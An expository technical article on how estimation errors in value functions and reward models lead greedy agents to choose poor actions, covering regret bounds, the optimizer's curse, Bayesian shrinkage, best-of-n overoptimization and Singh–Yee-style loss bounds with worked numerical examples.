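# How errors in learned value estimates turn into unsafe greedy actions

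## What a value estimate is and what it means to act greedily on it

An agent choosing between actions can rarely observe in advance what each one is worth, so it relies on a value estimate, a number that a learning algorithm or a calculation assigns to each action. In the simplest design, the agent acts greedily, meaning it takes the action with the highest estimate. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots tuned on human ratings all use some version of this rule. An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and a greedy agent takes it either way. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by collecting numerical rewards.

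### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, such as a chess position, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions.

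The agent aims to maximize the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. A reward k steps away is weighted by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interprets 1 − γ as the chance, at every step, that the agent permanently enters a state without rewards. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

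The state value V(s) of a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows that policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Optimal values are the values under the best possible policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example with a machine that is either good or worn. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2 and leaves it worn, while replacing it costs 0.5 and provides a good one. Keeping therefore gives the higher immediate reward. But with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a good machine has an optimal value of about 5.34, so replacing is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34, or about 4.31, while keeping is worth about 4.08.

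*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states what it calls the fundamental theorem of these processes: when there are finitely many states and actions, a policy is optimal in every state if and only if it always takes an action with the highest optimal action value. So if a greedy agent in such a process acts suboptimally, the values it uses must be wrong.

### Three actions, one bad estimate

Suppose an agent has to choose once among three actions. It has learned its value estimates from data that a base policy produced.

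| Action | True value | Estimate | Error | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 12 | 12 | 0 | 49.9% |
| C | −100 | 13 | +113 | 0.1% |

The true value is what an action is worth by the standard that matters, whether or not anyone can measure it. The error is the estimate minus the true value, so a positive error is an overestimate. The greedy action, here C, is the one with the highest estimate, with no allowance for uncertainty.

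Disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen action minus its true value. The agent estimated 13 and got −100, so the disappointment is 113. Regret is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the chosen one. The best action, B, was worth 12, so the regret is 112.

The average absolute error of these estimates over the data is 0.001 × 113, or 0.113, about one percent of what A or B is worth, which looks excellent by an ordinary test of accuracy. This average weights each error by how often the base policy incurred it, and Rawat remarks that errors in rarely visited places barely affect such weighted measures. The largest error is 113, a thousand times the average, and it is on C, which the base policy took once in a thousand choices but the greedy agent takes every time.

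Choosing C is also unsafe, which is different from having regret. An action is unsafe when its true value is below a floor set beforehand. A natural floor is the performance of something people already trust. For example, *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) calls a policy safe if it is guaranteed to do at least as well as a given baseline. Suppose the baseline is an old procedure that always takes A, so the floor is 10. A is then second best, with a regret of 2, but still safe, while C is 110 below the floor.

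Whether an action counts as unsafe depends on the floor. The base policy in the table earns 10.888 on average. If that were the floor, A would also count as unsafe, by 0.888, although nobody would call it dangerous. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) calls the signed difference the advantage of an action over the baseline. It defines an improvement as a new policy that matches or beats the baseline in every state, not just on average. If every available action lies below the floor, even the best one is unsafe, although it has no regret.

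### The regret inequality

Write v(x) for the true value of action x, u(x) for its estimate and e(x) = u(x) − v(x) for its error. Let b be the best action and g the greedy one. Substituting v = u − e into the definition of regret gives

v(b) − v(g) = e(g) − e(b) − [u(g) − u(b)].

The bracket is the estimated margin by which g beats b. It cannot be negative, because g has the highest estimate of all. Dropping it leaves

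regret ≤ e(g) − e(b).

Greedy regret is at most the error on the chosen action minus the error on the best action. In the example, this bound is 113 − 0 = 113. The chosen action's estimate exceeds the best action's by 13 − 12 = 1, and subtracting this margin from the bound gives the 112 that the agent lost.

Errors affect the greedy choice only through their differences between actions, so an error that all actions share cancels. If every estimate is 50 too high, the agent receives 50 less than it predicted but still chooses the best action. For the same reason, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) point out in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that subtracting a large constant from every estimate makes them all more cautious without changing the choice. Caution can change the choice only if the amount subtracted varies between actions.

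The direction of an error also matters. Overestimating the best action or underestimating a bad one does no harm, so a lower average error can come with a far worse decision. If the estimate for C had been −1,000, the average error over the data would have been 0.9, eight times what it was, but the agent would have taken B with no regret.

If no error exceeds some size ε in either direction, then e(g) is at most ε and e(b) at least −ε, so regret is at most 2ε. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves a bound of this form for the greedy action in each state. (When errors recur over many steps, the loss can grow by a further factor of 1/(1 − γ), as *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) shows and a later section explains.) The inequality also implies that an action worse than the best by some gap can be chosen only if its error exceeds the best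 action's error by at least that gap. A disturbance of a given size in the scores can therefore change the greedy action only where the gap is at most twice that size, which is the condition in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026).

Some authors find this reassuring, because a wrong choice across a large gap does more harm but is less likely than one across a small gap (*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, 2014). *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) concludes that noise does real damage only when the gap is about as large as the noise and neither is small. That is correct, but it is reassuring only if the errors are no larger for terrible actions than for good ones. Competent base policies avoid terrible actions, so the data contain few examples of them, and the estimates for those actions may well be the least accurate. For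 example, C has an error of 113, which exceeds its gap of 112.

Buckman and colleagues prove a more general version that allows comparison with any option x, not just the best one. Regret is at most the shortfall of x against the best option, plus the amount by which x is underestimated, plus the largest overestimate of any option. Because x can be any option, the first two terms are small if just one decent option has a fair estimate. The last term is small only if no option has a large overestimate, which is a much harder condition to meet and gets harder as the number of options grows. The bound can't be tightened in general. If two options are worth 0 and 1 and both are estimated at 1, choosing the worthless one gives a regret of 1, which equals the bound.

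### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

With language models, the task often has a single step. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and the value estimate comes from a reward model, which is trained to score responses, usually on human comparisons between pairs of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, the model gives a probability of about 73% that a person prefers it.

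Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves all those probabilities unchanged, so the training data don't determine the absolute level of the scores, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The regret inequality still holds because the constants cancel, but disappointment has no definite size until someone chooses a zero point.

The simplest way to act on a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Larger n means stronger selection. Researchers measure how far selection or training has moved a policy from the base policy using the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the base probability. It is zero when the two policies are identical. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) quotes an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, which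 is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

If A, B and C are three possible responses to one prompt, a single draw from the base policy is worth 10.89 on average. Best-of-4 is worth 11.43, because four draws nearly always include B and seldom include C. Best-of-16 is worth only 10.22. With n = 1,000, the draws include C 63% of the time and the average true value is about −59, even though the average score has kept rising. Researchers call this overoptimization: the score rises while the true value falls. The fully greedy policy, which always answers C, has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the base policy. The divergence is 0.70 for always answering B and 0.69 for always answering A, so KL divergence measures how unusual a policy's choices are, not whether they are good.

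### Four sources of error

The inequality holds whatever caused the errors. The cause does decide what could remove them.

Sampling noise comes from having too few observations. An average of observed returns converges on the true value as observations accumulate, and standard bounds on its error shrink in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Buckman and colleagues show that this noise can cause a large loss even with simple averages and no neural network. In their example, one of 1,000 actions pays out 99% of the time and the rest pay out 1% of the time. The data contain 10,000 trials of the good action and one trial of each of the others. About ten of the bad actions will have paid out on their only trial, while the good one will almost certainly have failed at least once. The greedy agent therefore picks one of those bad actions and loses 0.98 in expected reward, although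 the average error over the data is below 0.003.

Limited function approximation means that a model cannot represent the true values, however much data it has. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains that when there are too many states to list, the agent must fit a function with fewer parameters than there are states. If the inputs to that function do not distinguish B from C, the best fit in squared error gives both the average of their values in the data, 11.776. That overestimates C by almost 112, and no amount of additional data like this would change the estimate.

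Extrapolation beyond the data occurs when a value is estimated for an action the base policy never took. A table of averages has no entry for such an action, and in their small grid-world experiments Buckman and colleagues had to fill these gaps with random numbers. A neural network fills them by generalizing from other cases, so the number of visits to a state no longer shows how reliable its value is. Reliability depends instead on coverage, which is how well the data represent the actions the new policy would take. More data from the same base policy do not help if that policy never takes those actions. C is a borderline case between extrapolation and sampling noise, because 1,000 records would contain one example of it on average and have a 37% chance of containing none.

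Finally, the reward may measure the wrong thing. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might find a way to capture them but lose the game. This could happen even if its estimates of future captures were flawless. Captures are a proxy, a measure that the agent optimizes in place of the true value. Lambert says that a reward model's signal is likewise at best a proxy for what people want. Sampling noise, a limited function and poor coverage make the estimate differ from the value of the recorded reward, but here the recorded reward itself differs from the true value, so more data, a larger model and wider coverage do not help. Testing the estimates on new records does not reveal the problem either, because those records contain the same reward.

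## The optimizer's curse: why the chosen option disappoints

An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero over repeated samples. Even when sampling noise is as likely to make an estimate too low as too high, an agent that takes the option with the highest unbiased estimate gets, on average, less than it estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that it comes from choosing the highest estimate, not from bias in the estimates.

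Harrison and March had noticed something similar in 1984, when they wrote about "postdecision surprise", the realized value of a choice minus the value estimated for it. Economists also already knew of a related effect in auctions, the winner's curse. When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bid tends to come from a firm that underestimated its costs, so the winner often loses money. The optimizer's curse differs in that a single decision-maker, rather than several rival bidders, makes all the errors.

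### The proof

As before, v(x) is the true value of option x and u(x) its estimate, b is the best option and g the greedy choice. The disappointment is u(g) − v(g), and

u(g) − v(g) ≥ u(g) − v(b) ≥ u(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as g, and the second because g has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error in the estimate of b, which averages zero over the noise because that estimate is unbiased. So the average disappointment cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that if one option is strictly better than the rest, the average disappointment is zero only when the agent is certain to choose that option.

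The error on g need not average zero, even though every estimate is unbiased, because g, unlike b, depends on the noise. An option is more likely to come out on top when its error is positive, so coming out on top is evidence of a positive error. The proof still works if only the best option's estimate is unbiased, so making every other estimate more cautious would not be enough to rule out disappointment.

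The middle expression in the proof separates disappointment from regret. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study how firms pick the best treatment from a randomized experiment, and their version of the relation is

disappointment = regret + [u(g) − v(b)].

The bracketed term is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. Its average is also at least zero, by the second step of the proof. So with unbiased estimates, average regret is never larger than average disappointment, though it can be far smaller.

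### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three is positive unless all three are negative, so the agent overestimates its choice seven times out of eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the average disappointment because the chosen option is worth zero. Regret is zero because all three options are equally good.

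The disappointment shrinks as the options' values move further apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ after a reader found an error in the simulation. Some of the corrected figures are below, with the average regret that follows from the same assumptions.

| Gap Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option | Average regret |
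|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

For a gap of 1, the paper gave a disappointment of 0.22, which matches the average of the bracket in the identity above. Adding the regret of 0.32 gives the correct value, 0.54. The table also shows that disappointment and regret predict each other poorly. Disappointment is greatest when the options are equal and a wrong choice loses no value, while regret is greatest at a gap of roughly one standard deviation, where mistakes are still common and already lose substantial value.

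The disappointment grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal value: 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options.

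The average disappointment grows slowly with the number of options if the noise is normal. With a standard deviation of σ, the largest of n errors averages at most σ√(2 ln n). For any t > 0, exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all n errors, and each term in that sum averages exp(t²σ²/2). The largest error therefore averages at most (ln n)/t + tσ²/2, and setting t = √(2 ln n)/σ minimizes this and gives the bound. The bound also limits the average disappointment when the options differ in value, because the error on the chosen option cannot exceed the largest error. A thousand equal options give an average disappointment of 3.2 standard deviations and a million give 4.9, an increase that is this small only because large normal errors are so rare.

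Errors that all the options share don't affect which one is chosen, and they don't add to the average disappointment either. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal value, each estimated too high or too low by the same fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the agent is too optimistic half the time and too pessimistic the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. If they are always wrong in opposite directions, the agent always picks the option whose estimate is too high. In practice, many errors are partly shared. For example, Smith and Winkler mention that rival plans for developing an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there.

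### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what one believed beforehand. Suppose that true values vary between options with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that the noise on an option's estimate has standard deviation σ. If both are normal, the average true value of options with estimate u is

α u + (1 − α) m, where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

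This is the posterior mean, with the distribution of true values as the prior. The formula shrinks each estimate toward the prior mean, and shrinks it more when the noise is large relative to the real differences between options. The blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) gives an example with charities whose true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. An estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200 if the error has a standard deviation of 50 (α = 0.8), and to 50 if the error has a standard deviation of 200 (α = 0.2).

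With the right prior, this removes the average disappointment completely. An option's posterior mean is the average of its true value given the data. The agent chooses using only the data, so for any set of data, the chosen option is worth, on average, exactly its posterior mean. The last step of the earlier proof fails here because shrinking pulls the best option's estimate down on average, so that estimate is no longer unbiased for a given true value.

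Shrinking the estimates makes the agent's expectations more accurate but does not necessarily improve its choice. Suppose three options have true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise in their estimates also has standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 1.20. Since the shrinkage factor α is one half, the option with that estimate is worth 0.60 on average, and the average disappointment is 0.60. After shrinking, the agent expects 0.60 and gets 0.60 on average. But it still chooses the same option, because halving all three estimates does not change which is largest. The best of the three options is worth 0.85 on average, so the agent loses 0.25 with or without the correction, and only better data could reduce that loss.

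The same holds whenever the options have equal noise and a common prior, since every estimate then goes through the same increasing function. In these cases the curse causes no regret that shrinking could remove. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, a blog post from July, describes the problem in this spirit: the optimizer's decisions are not bad, but the naive estimate of what they will bring is too high. In a paper of 2007, he and two co-authors had found the same bias in decision trees. If an analyst takes the better-looking branch at each decision and then averages the estimates of those branches, the value of the whole tree comes out too high. The error can matter even when every decision in the tree is the best available, for example if someone uses the total to decide whether to begin at all. (Learning algorithms that repeatedly take a maximum over their own estimates pass the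 same bias on from one update to the next.)

For low regret, Berman and colleagues recommend choosing with the uncorrected estimates from the full sample. Some corrections subtract an estimate of the winner's bias after the choice, so they cannot affect regret. Others increase it. For example, choosing on half of the data and estimating the winner's value on the other half removes the disappointment, because the second half played no part in the choice, but the choice then depends on half as much evidence. For two options one unit apart, with unit noise in each full-sample estimate, the chance of choosing the wrong one increases from 24% to 31%, and regret increases in proportion.

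### When some estimates are noisier than others

That advice depends on the value estimates being about equally noisy. If some are noisier than others, the highest estimate is disproportionately likely to be a noisy one, and shrinking the estimates can change which option is chosen.

Suppose a raffle winner can choose either a book worth 10 or one of several widgets worth 1 each, and takes the prize with the highest estimated value. The estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. With ten widgets, the highest widget estimate averages 7.2, and the winner takes a widget 13% of the time. With about 50 widgets, it averages 10, the book's true value, and the winner takes a widget 47% of the time. With 200 widgets, the winner takes a widget 86% of the time, and the chosen prize is worth only 2.3 on average, compared with 8.8 when there were ten. The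 prize is worth less because each added widget, though no better than the others, gives the winner another chance to greatly overestimate one.

Suppose the winner shrinks the estimates toward a vague prior, the same for every prize, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. Then α, the weight on the estimate, is 0.94 for the book and 0.5 for a widget. If both have an estimate of 10, the book's becomes 9.7 and the widget's 7.5. With 50 widgets, the winner now takes one 5% of the time instead of 47%. The prior doesn't favor any prize, so this change comes from shrinking the less reliable estimates more.

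titotal's simulations show the same reversal without an obvious best option. They compare 15 well-studied charities, whose estimates have an error of 50, with 15 speculative ones, whose estimates have an error of 200. The true effects of both groups come from the same distribution. Taking the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Simply ignoring the speculative group and taking the best-looking of the others saved nearly twice as many lives. After shrinking, the choice fell on a well-studied charity 90% of the time, and on the better of the two groups' front-runners about 75% of the time. Gelman's description is therefore right for equally uncertain options but too mild for cases like this one, where the unadjusted ranking does lead to bad decisions.

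If the prior is right, choosing by posterior means is never worse on average than choosing by the raw estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this in one line. Given any data, an option's expected true value is its posterior mean, so the option with the highest posterior mean is the best choice.

Shrinking the estimates would also keep the agent that had to choose among A, B and C from taking C. Suppose it had 500 records of A, 499 of B and one of C, and that single rewards vary with a standard deviation of 100. With a prior mean of 5 and a prior standard deviation of 10, the estimate for B falls from 12 to 10.8 and the estimate for C from 13 to 5.1, so the agent takes B. The correction works here because it discounts an estimate based on one record, but it doesn't detect that C is terrible. C is still overestimated by 105, and the agent would take it if the only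 alternative were a safe action worth 4.

### When the prior is wrong or unknown

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the probability distributions come from. An agent never observes true values, so it cannot directly measure how much they vary. titotal adds that the size of the errors is just as hard to establish, and that good records of past predictions and outcomes tend to exist where uncertainty was already low. Someone who treats partly shared errors as independent will also correct too much.

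A wrong prior can change how much the chosen option disappoints without changing which option the agent chooses. In the earlier example, the true values and noise of the three options both have a standard deviation of 1. If the agent believes that the true values have a standard deviation of 2, it shrinks its estimates too little, expects 0.96 and gets 0.60. If it believes they have a standard deviation of 0.5, it expects 0.24 but still gets 0.60, because it makes the same choice. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, priors are generally too wide because people use wide priors to express ignorance, so some disappointment usually remains. With an extremely wide prior, the correction disappears.

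When the noise is unequal, correcting with a wrong prior can do more harm than not correcting at all. Suppose the prior mean in the raffle is 20 instead of 5. The estimate for a typical widget then rises from 1 to 10.5, about level with the book's 10.6, and the agent almost always chooses whichever of the 50 widgets has the highest estimate. Shrinking pulls the least reliable estimates most strongly toward the prior mean, so it makes the agent cautious only if that mean is low compared with the values of the options worth choosing. If the prior is too optimistic, shrinking makes the agent favor the options it knows least about.

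Another approach, empirical Bayes, estimates the prior from the options themselves. Berman and colleagues use the average of all the estimates as the prior mean, and calculate the prior variance τ² by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance between options. With few options the result is unstable. For two options with unit noise variance and estimates of 3 and 1, the method gives τ² = 1 and shrinks the estimates to 2.5 and 1.5. If the estimates are 2 and 1, it gives τ² = 0 and shrinks both to 1.5, so it no longer ranks one option above the other. If one option really is far better than the rest, shrinking its estimate toward the average underestimates its value.

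Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, try to avoid that last problem for product experiments at Meta. Ordinary shrinkage removes a fixed fraction of every estimate. Their method widens the prior for experiments with extreme results, so the amount it removes approaches zero as the estimate grows. With a prior mean of 0 and unit variances for both the prior and the noise, ordinary shrinkage turns an estimate of 10 into 5, while theirs turns it into about 9.6. They reported less bias and better-calibrated intervals than with existing methods, both in simulations and on Meta's experiments. Their approach makes sense if a very high estimate is usually a real success. If it is more often a very large error, as with action C, the method barely corrects the estimates that most need correcting.

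Mudd and colleagues also clarify when a Bayesian can ignore the selection. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a posterior already takes all the data into account, so it needs no further adjustment for how an option was chosen. Mudd and colleagues accept this when a company tests many different product changes and estimates the effects of those it launches, but not when it tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the tests that passed. The posterior then leaves out the data the analyst discarded. An agent that scored the same action many times and kept only the highest score would make the same mistake.

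Adjusting the estimates with the right prior removes the optimizer's curse, because the posterior mean of the chosen option is then correct on average for any data. A reader of Muehlhauser's article objected that adjusted estimates are just another set of estimates, so choosing the highest should bring the problem back. The objection is partly right when the prior is wrong, since the agent will then tend to choose options whose value the prior overstates. Goodhart's curse is the stronger claim that a powerful optimizer will find and magnify any such flaw.

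Other approaches don't require a credible prior, but they need other inputs. Gelman and his co-authors also considered the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model, measures how much the highest estimate overshoots in the simulations and subtracts that amount. This corrects the expected value of the chosen option but doesn't change which option is chosen. Berman and colleagues explain that the standard version is also unreliable when the top options are nearly tied, which is when the bias is largest. Ben-Haim suggests changing the rule for choosing instead. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be off by the most standard deviations before its value falls below that minimum. With a minimum of 5 in the raffle, the estimate for a book valued at 10 can be five standard deviations too high, but the estimate for a widget valued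 at 10 can be only 1.25 too high. A widget would need an estimate of 25 to match the book. The agent still needs to know how noisy each estimate is.

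## How much a greedy policy can lose to estimation error

An agent whose value estimates are all within ε of the true values has a regret of at most 2ε in a single choice, but it can repeat the same mistake over many steps. Singh and Yee (1994) showed in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that the resulting loss is still bounded. This mattered because convergence proofs in reinforcement learning commonly assumed a table with a separate entry for each state, while large problems required fitted functions, which are rarely exact. Singh and Yee credited the result to a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas and tightened his bound by a factor of γ, the discount factor.

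### The bound and its proof

Let V(s) be the optimal value of state s, U(s) the estimate of it, and W(s) the value that the greedy policy actually achieves from s. The agent knows the rewards and the transition probabilities. In each state it takes the action a with the highest

R(s, a) + γ E[U | a],

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and E[U | a] is the average estimate over the states that a can lead to. If every estimate is within ε of the optimal value, then in every state

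V(s) − W(s) ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

To prove this, take the state z where the greedy policy loses most, and call that loss L. Let b be the best action in z and g the greedy one. Since the agent chose g,

R(z, g) + γ E[U | g] ≥ R(z, b) + γ E[U | b].

Replacing the estimates U with the optimal values V changes each side by at most γε, so

(R(z, b) + γ E[V | b]) − (R(z, g) + γ E[V | g]) ≤ 2γε.

The left-hand side is the one-step regret, the loss from taking g once and acting optimally afterward. But the agent keeps acting greedily, so its total loss also includes its loss from the next state, discounted by γ. No state has a loss above L, so L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

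By the same reasoning, the total loss from any starting state is the discounted sum of the one-step regrets in the states the greedy policy visits. An error elsewhere matters only if it makes the agent pass up a better action.

Many algorithms learn action values instead, which the agent can compare without a model. The bound is then 2ε/(1 − γ), which is slightly larger because γ discounts errors in the next states' values but not errors in the action values. If the agent uses state values but also misjudges the expected rewards by up to δ, the bound becomes (2γε + 2δ)/(1 − γ).

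The last column of the table shows how small the error in the state values must be to guarantee a loss of at most 10% of the value range. The error is given as a share of the same range, which runs from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) because the column assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor γ | Bound for state values | Bound for action values | Error allowed for a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18ε | 20ε | 0.56% |
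| 0.99 | 198ε | 200ε | 0.051% |
| 0.999 | 1,998ε | 2,000ε | 0.005% |

When γ is 0.99, an error of 1% of the range gives a bound on the loss of 198% of the range, which is more than any policy could lose. The lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* add that the best achievable value may be far below 1/(1 − γ). If the best achievable value is 0.01, a guarantee of losing at most 0.5 is worthless.

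In *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas (2019) tightens the bound by setting ε to half the difference between the highest and lowest errors, since shared errors cancel here too. If the errors range from 49 to 51, the effective ε is 1.

### An example that reaches the bound

Bertsekas gives an example with only two states in which the agent loses exactly as much as the bound allows. *Upper bounds on policy loss* suggests that the bound is probably loose, and that may still be true of most problems.

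In this example, the agent tries to minimize cost. In state 1, it can stay at a cost of 2γε or move to state 2, where it remains forever. Moving to state 2 and remaining there cost nothing, so the optimal future cost is zero in both states. Suppose the agent estimates this cost as −ε in state 1 and +ε in state 2. Staying then appears to cost 2γε − γε = γε, and leaving appears to cost 0 + γε = γε. Because the options tie, a greedy agent may stay. It faces the same tie at the next step, and if it stays forever, its total discounted cost is 2γε/(1 − γ).

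With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the agent incurs a cost of 1.98 per step and a total discounted cost of 198, although neither estimate is off by more than 1. If the cost of staying were slightly lower, the agent would strictly prefer to stay. Bertsekas explains that a small difference in cost per step is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) in the total costs of the policies, yet an estimation error as small as the per-step difference is enough to hide it.

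The loss reaches the bound only if, at every step, the agent overestimates the value of the state it moves to and underestimates the value of the state it should move to, each by the full ε. Independent errors across many states would rarely produce this pattern. But a greedy agent tends to move to states it overestimates, and if an error keeps it in one state, two wrong estimates are enough to make it repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

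### Errors too small to matter

The loss changes in jumps as the error grows. The action gap of a state is the difference in true value between its best action and its next-best one. The regret from one step is either zero or at least as large as this gap. The greedy policy is therefore optimal if the gap exceeds 2γε in every state, or 2ε for an agent that uses action values. *Contractive Models*, a chapter of Bertsekas's book *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, proves more generally that when there are finitely many policies, greedy choices lose nothing if the error is below some positive threshold.

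In the earlier example of a worn machine, replacing it was worth about 4.31 and keeping it about 4.08, a gap of 0.23. Errors below 0.115 in these action values cannot change the choice, but slightly larger errors in opposite directions can make the agent keep the worn machine forever. Keeping it forever is worth only 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent loses 2.31, ten times the gap. Improving accuracy might save more than half of the machine's value or nothing at all, depending on whether it brings the errors below 0.115.

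### Checking the estimates against each other

Measuring ε requires knowing the optimal values, but an agent with a model can check whether its estimates are consistent. For each state, it computes the backup, which is the highest R(s, a) + γ E[U | a] over all actions, and subtracts it from U(s). The difference, called the Bellman residual, is zero in every state only if the estimates equal the optimal values.

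If no residual exceeds r in absolute value, every estimate is within r/(1 − γ) of the optimal value. Substituting this for ε in Singh and Yee's bound limits the loss to 2γr/(1 − γ)². Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird found a much tighter bound, which Petrik and Zilberstein (2010) state as 2r/(1 − γ) in *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation*. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.01, it limits the loss to 2 instead of 198.

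The tighter bound comes from comparing the values of the optimal and greedy policies with the estimates. The optimal value is at most r/(1 − γ) above the estimate, and the greedy policy's value is at most r/(1 − γ) below it, so the greedy policy loses at most 2r/(1 − γ). The substitution gives a looser bound because it multiplies by 1/(1 − γ) twice, first to turn residuals into value errors and then to turn value errors into losses. If no estimate is below its backup, none is below the optimal value either, and the tighter bound halves to r/(1 − γ).

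Petrik and Zilberstein also derive an exact formula. The loss from a starting state is its optimal value minus its estimated value, plus the sum of each state's residual weighted by the discounted number of times the greedy policy visits that state. In the two-state example with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the optimal value of state 1 is 0 and its estimate is 1, since a negative cost is a positive value. The backup is −0.99, so the residual is 1 − (−0.99) = 1.99. The discounted number of visits is 100, so the loss is −1 + 199 = 198.

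The formula implies that a test needs to cover the states the greedy policy visits, because residuals can be large there even if their average over the base policy's data is tiny. Calculating every residual is impractical in a large problem. Petrik and Zilberstein show that finding the estimates with the smallest worst residual is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Residuals also can't reveal a mistaken reward, because the backups use the same reward.

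### Looking several steps ahead

An agent with a model can plan further ahead before relying on its value estimates. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy that does this. The agent finds the plan for the next h steps that maximizes the discounted rewards along the way plus γʰ times the estimated value of the final state. It takes the first action of that plan and plans again from the next state.

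Bertsekas proves that a policy that plans h steps ahead loses at most 2γʰε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the value estimates. Planning h steps ahead is equivalent to backing up every estimate h − 1 times and then acting greedily, and each round of backups multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε for one step, 181ε for ten and 73ε for 100. Planning therefore tightens the bound substantially only when h is comparable to 1/(1 − γ).

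Individual mistakes can disappear much sooner. In the two-state example with ε = 1, leaving immediately appears to cost 0.98 over two steps, while any plan that starts by staying appears to cost 2.96, so the agent leaves. However, Bertsekas warns that a better bound does not ensure a better policy, and that looking further ahead sometimes makes the agent perform worse.

Another difficulty, described by Efroni and colleagues, is that a mixture of two policies can be worse than either, even when all the values are exact. In their example, a hesitant agent never steps onto a tightrope and earns nothing, while a confident one crosses it to reach a goal. An agent that randomly mixes the two policies may step onto the rope, hesitate and fall, which is worse than never trying. If an agent looks one step ahead using the exact values of its old policy, any mixture of the old and new policies is at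 least as good as the old one. With longer lookahead, only a complete switch to the new policy guarantees this.

All of this assumes an accurate model. Suppose instead that the model predicts the next states correctly but misjudges each reward by up to δ. The error in the value of an h-step plan is then at most

δ(1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ) + γʰε.

As h grows, the limit moves from about ε toward δ/(1 − γ), so longer plans are more reliable only if ε is larger than δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, planning 100 steps ahead reduces the limit from about 10 to 6.8 if δ is 0.05, but raises it to 16 if δ is 0.2.

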